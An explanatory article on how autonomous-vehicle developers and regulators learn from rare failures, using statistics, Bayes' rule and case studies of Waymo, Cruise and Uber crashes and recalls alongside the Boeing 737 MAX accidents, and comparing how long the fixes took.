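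More precise claims about deaths would require much more driving. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a human-like death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years at four million miles a week. Showing that autonomous cars cause a fifth fewer deaths than human drivers would take about five billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that around 43 people would die over that distance, even if the cars were as safe as claimed.

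### Miles or encounters

Miles driven are a poor measure of exposure to a failure that can happen only in one kind of situation. A car won't meet a stopped school bus on a freeway or during the school holidays, so those miles are no evidence that it would stop for one. Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 covers a summer when few school buses were running. The number of stopped school buses its cars have met since the repair would be more informative than the number of weeks or miles.

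Engineers who assess safety software usually count failures per decision. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use this measure for software that has to make the right decision when a situation calls for one, as distinct from software that works continuously, such as a telephone exchange. In their example, a monitor that either allows the car's next move or intervenes makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. It intervenes unnecessarily twice and allows a dangerous move twice.

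A shared record that listed only "four failures" would not show this difference. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Their method also assumes that decisions are independent, which they acknowledge is only approximately true. A monitor may make dozens of decisions while the car approaches one school bus, but together these are closer to one independent test than to dozens.

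Encounters are harder to count than miles. If the car's own software counts them, it will leave out every bus it failed to recognise, so the record will omit both the encounter and the failure. The count has to come from an independent source, such as bus routes and timetables. Miles are also the better measure of the total danger to the public, since people are at risk from every kind of failure, including those nobody has thought to count.

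To test a particular fix, though, developers can arrange encounters instead of waiting for them. The hypothetical fleet that drove over fire hoses came across a hose or cable once every 250,000 miles. If it drives over one every 50 million miles, it fails in one encounter out of 200, and the rule of three requires 600 encounters without a failure after the repair. Those would take the same 150 million miles as before on the road, but engineers could drive at a hose 600 times on a test track in a couple of weeks.

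The engineers would have to test the car under the conditions that caused the failure. If the software fails only when the road is wet and a street lamp makes the hose shine like paint, 600 runs on dry asphalt would not show whether the fix works. But if the engineers know about the lamp and the water, and the old software failed half the time under those conditions, they need only five clean runs, because an uncorrected car would manage five in a row just 3% of the time. A competitor could run the same test if the developer shared those conditions.

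## What one accident can teach

Engineers must know which conditions caused a failure before they can recreate them. One recording is seldom enough to identify those conditions, because several explanations usually fit it, and each predicts a different set of future failures.

Suppose one of the invented developer's taxis drives over a fire hose on a wet night, skids and hits the fire engine. The log shows that a street lamp made the hose shine, that the software labelled it a painted line with only 60% confidence, and that the car never braked. The engineers could blame the glare, a general weakness with long, thin objects lying across the lane, or the planning software, which relied on such an uncertain label.

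If engineers blame the glare, they might make the car stop for any shiny line near a fire engine at night. That would have prevented this crash, but the next taxi could still drive over a cable at a street fair in daylight. If they blame the weakness with thin objects, they might train the software to avoid anything long that rises above the road surface, including hoses, cables and ropes. If they blame the planning software, they might make the car brake whenever it isn't sure that a line is paint. It would stop for hoses and cables, but also for tar seams, tyre marks and shadows.

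A correction that broad can easily do more harm than the fault. If it causes one needless stop every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives a million miles a week will make 1,000 needless stops a week. If one in 5,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, the new rule causes a crash every five weeks, whereas the original fault sent a car over a hose about once every 50 weeks.

Bayes' rule shows why the crash alone can't tell the engineers which explanation to believe. For two explanations A and B,

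odds of A against B after the crash = odds before the crash × P(log | A) / P(log | B)

where P(log | A) is the probability of getting this log if A is true. If A and B make the log equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they were. The engineers have learned that something is wrong, but they are no closer to knowing what. They need a case on which the explanations disagree, such as a dry hose at noon. If the software misreads that too, glare isn't the whole story.

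Several explanations can also be true at once. The taxi might have stopped if the lamp, the rain or the planner's reliance on a weak label had been absent. The developer has to decide which of these to address, and it can't do much about lamps or rain.

### Four uses for one recording

The simplest way to learn from the recording is to give it more weight in training. If engineers count it 10,000 times in a set of a million examples, it makes up about 1% of the total, enough to noticeably affect the loss. But the network is still training on only one image of the accident. It may get that image right by learning that a red fire engine means "stop", in which case the car could still drive over the next hose if the fire engine is parked round the corner.

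Generated variants make this shortcut harder to learn. If the fire engine is missing from half of them, the network can't rely on it. But if the street lamp is lit in every scene, even thousands of scenes would not reveal a fault that depends on the lamp's position. Some variations also change what the car should do. Fire crews sometimes lay ramps over a hose so that traffic can cross, and a car whose network has learned to stop there too will block the road.

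The developer can also keep the recording as a test for later versions, as Tesla does, but the test becomes less informative each time engineers use the result to choose between candidate fixes. If a useless change has probability q of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of k useless changes passes is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 10% and 20 candidates, that comes to 88%. The engineers can guard against this by not looking at some variants until they have chosen a fix.

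A hand-written rule may also fit the accident too closely, because the engineer who writes it has that accident in mind. A rule to stop for any hose is sensible on a quiet street but dangerous on a level crossing, and nothing in the recording would prompt the engineer to think of trains.

### Would the new software have avoided the crash?

Once engineers have a candidate fix, they usually test it with a counterfactual replay. They start the recorded scene a few seconds before the crash, give the new software control of the car, simulate how other road users would react, and see whether the car still crashes.

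A failed replay is a good reason to reject a fix, but a pass is a much weaker reason to accept one. A fix that works in general will pass, but so will one that works only in this scene or one that keeps the car from moving at all. By Bayes' rule again, a result that is nearly certain whether or not the fix works in general is little evidence either way.

The result of a replay also depends on when it starts. If it begins a minute before the crash, the new software may drive slightly slower and arrive after the danger has gone. Engineers can prevent this by starting the car at its original position and speed just before the crash, but then they test only its last-second reaction and may miss a better fix, such as slowing down three streets earlier.

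Uber ran such a replay after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her path, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone.

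When Uber ran changed software on the sensor data from that night, the new version recognised a pedestrian about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved to test its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's result is more informative because a system tuned to one person's exact path would probably have failed in more of the variations.

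The discarded path and the one-second delay were specific to Uber's software. A developer whose system keeps an object's path when its label changes would gain nothing from copying Uber's fix for the discarded path. But people cross dark roads away from crosswalks everywhere, and any developer could test how its system handles that the next day. Bored safety drivers were also a hazard for every company that relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes.

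### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek.

Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day. Four days later its safety board decided on a recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles. The filing defined the defect as slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads. (The cars in the school-bus incidents also reacted correctly at first but set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).)

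According to WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026), the software might mistake floodwater for asphalt, in which case Waymo would need to train its software to recognise water. Waymo's filing gives a different explanation, which is more credible because the company had the logs. If the filing is right, the car recognised the water but made a bad decision about it, so training on more pictures of floods would not be enough. The software may have underestimated the depth, overestimated what the car could cross at low speed, or judged that stopping on a fast road was more dangerous, and each mistake would need a different correction.

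The restrictions let Waymo act before it knew which of these was true, but they required it to predict where and when roads would flood, and a single flood is poor evidence for that too. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio on 20 April. On 20 May, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had sent any flash flood alert, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

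Waymo told reporters that official alerts are only one of the inputs it uses, so its restrictions were not simply a rule about alerts. They still failed in a storm that developed faster than expected. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) adds that the company did not answer a question about how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast can predict.

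The newspaper's videographer, Rachael Knudsen, was in another Waymo during the Atlanta storm, and it got stuck three times. First it tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Then, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane were getting through more easily. Only the second incident looks much like the San Antonio event, and even there the car apparently failed to slow down. The first involved choosing where to stop, and the third involved choosing a lane. A correction that made cars stop for deep water on fast roads might not have prevented any of the three.

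On 21 May, Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been down since April. Waymo was still working on the software. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA had told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that Waymo needed more data on such situations, probably from a lot of driving with a person supervising or at the wheel. Data from a few dozen roads flooded to different depths would also help Waymo choose between explanations by showing where the software went wrong.

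The cars returned to Atlanta about a week after the storm but didn't return to San Antonio until September, five months after the car went into the creek. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that Waymo had by then changed its weather alerts to react faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route. The article doesn't make clear whether these changes were the final remedy.

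Waymo's cars had trouble again in San Francisco's storm of 18 November. The company had reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand because of the forecast, and it suspended service across the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. The mayor said at least five cars had stopped on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane.

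Another car stopped in front of the water, which is roughly what the recall filing implied the San Antonio car should have done. But Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that it stopped in one of the few lanes traffic could still use and made the jam worse. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling) to drive through water". A bystander would see the same behavior whether the correction was too broad, the car was cautious and had never received the new software, or the car had correctly judged the water too deep. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which of these happened without the company's logs.

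A blocked lane is still much better than a car in a creek. Five days later, with another storm on the way, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Seven months after San Antonio, the company again responded to a serious flood by keeping its cars off the road.

### A woman under a car and a pickup on a hook

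The flooded church car park was an example of how a normally safe manoeuvre can be dangerous in the wrong place. On 2 October 2023, the same kind of mistake seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

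Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to clear the lane. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were still visible to one of the car's cameras. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and said that with its new software, the car would have stayed where it was.

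The misclassified impact was specific to Cruise, but any vehicle that can move after a collision might have somebody trapped under it. Most human drivers would get out and look. A rule never to move after a collision would have protected this woman, but it could leave another car on a railway line or in the way of an ambulance. The general lesson is that a car should check for people around and underneath it before deciding whether to move, which is much harder to program than a fixed rule to move or stay put.

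In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that before the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. This tenfold range reflects how little we can learn from one crash about how often such crashes happen.

The two Waymo crashes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 were less serious but easier to interpret. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software*, Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions.

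The second crash ruled out a freak sensor error in one car, but it showed little else because both cars ran the same software and hit the same pickup on the same day. Waymo still had to work out whether the problem affected only backward-facing pickups, anything on a tow hook, or any object that moves in a direction it doesn't face, such as a boat on a trailer or a car sliding on ice. Waymo's software made the wrong prediction, but a badly towed vehicle that takes up two lanes is a hazard for every driver.

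### Why the second 737 MAX crashed before the repair

The second Waymo crashed a few minutes after the first, too soon for anyone to diagnose and correct the fault. Boeing and the FAA had more than four months between the first and second 737 MAX crashes, but they did not fix the fault in that time.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. If the nose kept going down, pilots were to switch off the electric motor that moves the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing began to rewrite MCAS while other aircraft of the same model kept flying.

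In December 2018, the FAA predicted 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS as it was (US House transportation committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years (an assumption made here only for the arithmetic), there would be one crash for every 9,400 aircraft-years of service. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying at the time, and together they would complete about 145 aircraft-years in the next 19 weeks. At that rate, the chance of a crash in that period was under 2%.

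Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 19 weeks after the Lion Air flight, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

Two crashes in the aircraft's first two years of service make it far more likely that the estimate was too low, though the second crash could have been very bad luck. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, with alarms going off. The FAA had no good evidence for that figure, and its main example of pilots facing this failure was a crew that had died.

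The FAA's interim instructions after the Lion Air crash had the same weakness, because they addressed only one of two possible explanations. The pilots might have failed to recognise a problem for which a procedure existed, in which case a reminder would help. Or MCAS could put an aircraft into a state from which even a competent crew might not recover. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but at their speed the forces on the tail were too great for them to move it by hand. The motor then came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

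Investigators could also study a flight from the night before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft developed the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor and flew on to Jakarta. The flight was evidence both that the fault could bring down an aircraft and that a crew could survive it, so anyone who already believed that pilots would cope could take it as confirmation.

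### Learning from what nearly happened

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, is about how organisations learn from very little experience. They argue that an organisation can learn more from a single event by examining it in more detail and asking people with different interests to interpret it. It can also study near misses and imagine what might have happened if small things had gone differently.

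An accident is only one of the outcomes that could have followed from the same situation, and it may not be the most likely one. The same is true of a near miss. Suppose a taxi misses a cyclist by a foot, and engineers replay the scene 100 times with small random changes to the cyclist's speed and the taxi's braking. If 30 of the replays end in a collision, the event is closer to a third of a crash as evidence about the software, even though the records show no crash. Ten such near misses would give the developer more evidence than a single collision, without anyone being hurt.

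March, Sproull and Tamuz add warnings to this advice. A near miss shows both that disaster was close and that somebody avoided it, and we can't tell from the event alone which matters more. Imagined outcomes depend on the beliefs of whoever imagines them, so an organisation can invent a lot of experience that only confirms what it already believed. In the cyclist example, the figure of 30 out of 100 depends on how much the engineers let the braking vary. When everybody in an organisation agrees on what an accident meant, they can act together quickly, but they may still be wrong, and their agreement may stop them from noticing a better interpretation.

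Waymo had near misses before the San Antonio car went into the creek. In September 2025, cars with passengers got stuck in floodwater in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt, tow trucks pulled the cars out, and service resumed after three days. In December, the company suspended its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. About two weeks before 20 April, high water caught another Waymo in San Antonio, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. One could equally have concluded from these events that a tow truck and a short pause were enough to deal with floods, or that the cars would keep driving into water until it was deep and fast enough to carry one away.

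## How long a working fix takes

Waymo went months without a finished fix for how its cars handle floods. Every car had a fix for passing stopped school buses eight weeks after the first known case, but some kept passing them.

The fault came from a conflict between two parts of the software, according to Waymo's recall report, which NHTSA published in December 2025. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new method, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

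Waymo's cars had the same features before August and didn't do this. The new predictions may even have been more accurate on average, so engineers who tested each part separately could have missed the problem.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo noticed this through its own monitoring, but only later recognised it as the first known case of the fault. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send it out as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

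Of those 56 days, 38 passed before the decision, six between the decision and the first updated car, and 12 during the rollout. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Other companies' crash records could hardly have shortened the diagnosis, because the fault came from a change that only Waymo had made.

On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

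### Violations after the update

Outsiders could check this fix because Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district that it had updated its software. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

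The cameras recorded all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo was still sending out the hotfix on 14 November, so the five cars may not have received it, and their violations don't show that it failed. The district's complaint was still reasonable, because Waymo sent its reassuring letter on the first day of the rollout.

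Later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026)), and another followed on 14 January. That makes six in about eight weeks, but schools were closed for roughly three of those weeks, so the rate was still about one per school week. In the middle of this period, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the updates had improved its cars' performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)).

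The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesman said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The restriction would have prevented at least the 12 January violation, which happened at 7:55 a.m. Waymo would also have lost about eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. It later accepted comparable losses of service because of floods and freeway construction.

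In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. It told FOX 7 that it was recording "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers thought the cars might be misreading some buses' lights. Correcting the priority features would not solve that problem.

Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, complained that two or three more violations followed the test (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). But these violations came too soon after it to show that the data was useless. If Waymo had needed another 56 days to turn the recordings into a fix, the last car would have received it around the end of January.

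The district had issued Waymo 25 tickets by early March (Texas Tribune, 2026). That equals the 19 violations before the end of the rollout plus the six after it, so there seem to have been no new ones since 14 January. If violations had continued at one per school week, the chance of seven weeks without one would have been about 0.1%. Something had probably changed, but it could have been the software, the people who advise the cars remotely, or the routes. From the first known case to the last known violation in Austin, a working fix took at least 114 days, twice as long as the recall dates imply.

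Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets, and about 98% of people ticketed in the first term did not receive a second ticket. By that measure, one ticket was enough to correct most human drivers but not Waymo.

The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver does. Suppose a driver passes one in 50 stopped buses and meets ten more after getting a ticket. Even if the driver learned nothing from the ticket, the chance of no second offence is 82%. But Waymo's small share of the tickets doesn't show that its cars were better than human drivers either. For both comparisons, we would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

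### One symptom, several causes

In the 12 January violation, an empty Waymo approaching a school bus stopped on the other side of an undivided road in Austin was the first vehicle to stop, as it should have. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the service through which a distant human advises a driverless car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

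These details come from a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it isn't clear whether the agent had a poor view, misunderstood the question or simply made a mistake.

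The hotfix could not have prevented this violation. Waymo could train its agents better, show them clearer images, or have a second person check every "No" about a school bus. It could also improve the car's recognition of the lights, so that the car doesn't need to ask. NHTSA had seen that such a problem was possible. In the first item of its December letter, sent 40 days before this incident, it asked about the role of remote assistance around stopped buses.

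The Atlanta incident that started NHTSA's investigation may have had yet another cause. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway that its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car (NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). This could explain why the car set off, but it is a less convincing explanation of why the car then drove past the extended stop arm, as NHTSA recorded, because the arm should have been in view by then.

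The Atlanta incident happened on 22 September, the same date as the first event in Waymo's recall report. The two were probably separate, since the car in the report slowed to 5 mph and kept going, while the Atlanta car had stopped at a side street.

Waymo's cars were almost certainly passing stopped school buses before most of the cars received the August release. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta "since May", so at least one happened months before the release. Austin's record, which starts on 19 August, is less clear because the district's announcement gave no dates for individual violations and a few cars may have received the release early.

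Waymo's own account also suggests that the fault did not cause all the violations. It linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September onwards, while Austin and Atlanta together had reported 25 violations by mid-November. Waymo also wrote that its engineers were analysing "increased rates" of cars passing buses, so some cars must have passed buses before the increase.

At least two types of failure, and probably more, cause Waymos to drive past stopped school buses, though they look the same to the public. If the hotfix removed only the type that began in August, it may have worked as intended and still left children at risk from the others.

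### What the recall query can show

NHTSA opened its recall query on 6 November 2026, noting that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The query is an investigation, not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA will try to identify what caused the later incidents, and may then close the query or press Waymo for another recall.

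A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked, because the fleet drove far more miles in the later period. It drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and well over 100 million in the following year, even without counting the summer holidays. A fix that cut incidents per mile by five-sixths would still have left more incidents after it than before it.

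The public record doesn't show most incidents happening after the rollout, as NHTSA describes. The Austin and Atlanta districts reported 25 violations before the rollout ended, and Austin reported six afterwards. Either NHTSA knows of many incidents that the districts haven't publicised, or it has left out most of the earlier ones, perhaps because they had other causes.

Waymo said it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. That is good evidence for Austin, where every bus has cameras, but weaker evidence for places where a police officer would have to see a violation.

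### Why an update can break something else

The August release was meant to improve predictions, not to change how cars behaved around school buses. It shows that a developer can spread a new fault through a fleet the same way it spreads a correction.

Retraining a neural network carries a particular risk of this kind, because the same weights produce the car's behaviour in every situation. Suppose engineers retrain a network on a new scene. For each weight, they calculate how much the network's loss on that scene would rise if the weight increased. This list of numbers is called the gradient, g_new. Training moves the weights a small step of size η in the opposite direction. For an older scene with gradient g_old, the loss changes by approximately

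change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the results. In a network with two weights, g_new might be (3, 1) and g_old (−2, 1), so the sum is −6 + 1 = −5. With a step of 0.01, the loss on the new scene falls by about 0.10 and the loss on the old scene rises by about 0.05. If the sum had been positive, the loss on the old scene would have fallen too.

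A real network has so many weights, and a car encounters so many kinds of scene, that nobody can predict all these effects by inspection. If engineers train for a long time on the new scenes alone, the network may lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually guard against this by mixing old examples into the training, but this works only for situations that appear in those examples, and it leaves the new scenes with a smaller share of the training. Engineers can also limit how much the weights change, but then the correction may be too weak.

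Waymo attributed its August fault to the software feeding new predictions into features that had worked with the old ones, rather than to forgetting. A developer can cause that kind of regression without retraining anything, by editing code that another part of the software relies on.

The hotfix could have caused a regression of its own. It stopped the software from putting clearing the road ahead of staying still for a school bus. Before releasing such a change, engineers need to check that a car still makes way for an ambulance and doesn't wait indefinitely behind a parked school bus with its lights off.

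### Testing and rolling out a change

Developers guard against regressions by running the new software through scenes that earlier versions handled correctly. Suppose a developer has 10,000 such scenes and wants to be 95% confident that the car fails in fewer than one run in 100 of each. By the rule of three, it needs 300 runs per scene without a failure, or three million in total. If each run lasts 20 seconds, 1,000 computers running at normal speed need about 17 hours. Reviewing the failures takes engineers longer. Even if the car fails only one run in 1,000, they have to sort about 3,000 failures into harmless quirks of the simulator, old weaknesses and new faults.

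Even a large set of tests can miss an unusual combination. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that, according to Waymo, had to be true together. The pole stood within the road, with no hard edge mapped in front of it. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", presumably a low estimate of the harm from hitting it. The pole was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

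*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post, asked how a low damage score for utility poles had passed code reviews, simulation and road tests. It guessed that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and failed only because it was pulling over. If each of the four conditions held independently in one relevant encounter in ten, all four would occur together in one in 10,000. Testers who changed one condition at a time would never produce the crash.

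Because testing can miss such faults, developers usually send an update to some of their cars first and watch for trouble. This catches common regressions but not rare ones. Waymo linked 13 events to its school-bus fault over about 16 million miles, or one every 1.2 million miles. A trial of the August release on 100 cars would probably have missed the fault, because they would have driven about 65,000 miles a week and needed 19 weeks, on average, to produce one such event. The full release exposed the fault quickly, since the average wait across the whole fleet would be about four days.

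Rolling out an urgent fix cautiously also carries a risk, because the cars still waiting for the update keep the old fault. Waymo's rollouts have varied widely in length, and fleet size doesn't explain the differences. The software for the utility pole took five days to reach 672 cars, and the school-bus hotfix took 12 days to reach 3,067. An earlier update, for collisions with gates and chains, took 49 days to reach 1,212.

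### Repair times in recall filings

Recall filings make it possible to compare some repair times, though the dates don't always mean the same thing.

| Developer and failure | First known case | Fix in all affected cars | Days | Cases after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, utility pole | 21 May 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 16 | None listed four days later |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 12 January 2024 | 32 | None listed five weeks later |
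| Waymo, school buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 56 | Yes, from 1 December 2025 |
| Waymo, freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 79 | Yes, by November 2026 |
| Avride, lane changes | Before 6 May 2026 | Due by 31 August 2026 | Over 117 | Not known |
| Waymo, police directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 182 | Too soon to tell |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 4 December 2022 | 26 December 2024 | 753 | None listed by May 2025 |

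Waymo fixed the utility pole problem quickly partly because it could change both the map and the software. It began correcting the map on the day of the crash, adding hard edges between poles and the drivable surface. The towed-pickup fix, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), addressed a narrow situation that Waymo could identify from two crashes on one day.

Waymo took 753 days to address collisions with gates and chains, 47 times as long as it took for the pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions, none of which injured anyone. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024, and it improved the software in several steps, so the 753 days include more than one fix. Waymo attributed the collisions both to how its software detected the barriers and to how it responded to them. It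 claimed only that the last update had "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

Waymo may have taken longer because it had several types of failure to fix, while the pole crash involved only one. A chain, a swinging gate and a barrier arm look different and move differently. Minor damage doesn't explain the delay, since the pole crash hurt nobody either.

The construction-zone repair went through two rounds. In April 2026, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a construction zone by driving between the cones that separated it from the next lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and sent out new software between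 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles pointed out that these incidents followed corrective action over similar ones in May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The car that tried to pass the police may have had a different fault from the cars that entered the construction zone, so one correction might not fix both.

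The only row from another company is for Avride, a smaller robotaxi developer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents, Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August because their software might change lanes or merge without yielding. The 117 days in the table run from the start of the investigation to the deadline for the update, so they leave out the time between the crashes and the investigation.

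Seven recalls, six of them from Waymo, are too few to give a typical repair time or to show whether companies that share data repair faults faster. The sample also excludes every fault that a developer corrected without a recall, which may include the quickest repairs. The date of the "first known case" depends on how closely anyone was watching, so a fault that went unnoticed for a year can appear in the table as a fast repair.

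The filings show that Waymo took 16 days to fix one failure and more than two years to fix another, although it had the same kind of access to its recordings each time. Records from other developers might have revealed more kinds of gates or construction zones to test, but Waymo would still have had to change its own software and check the result.

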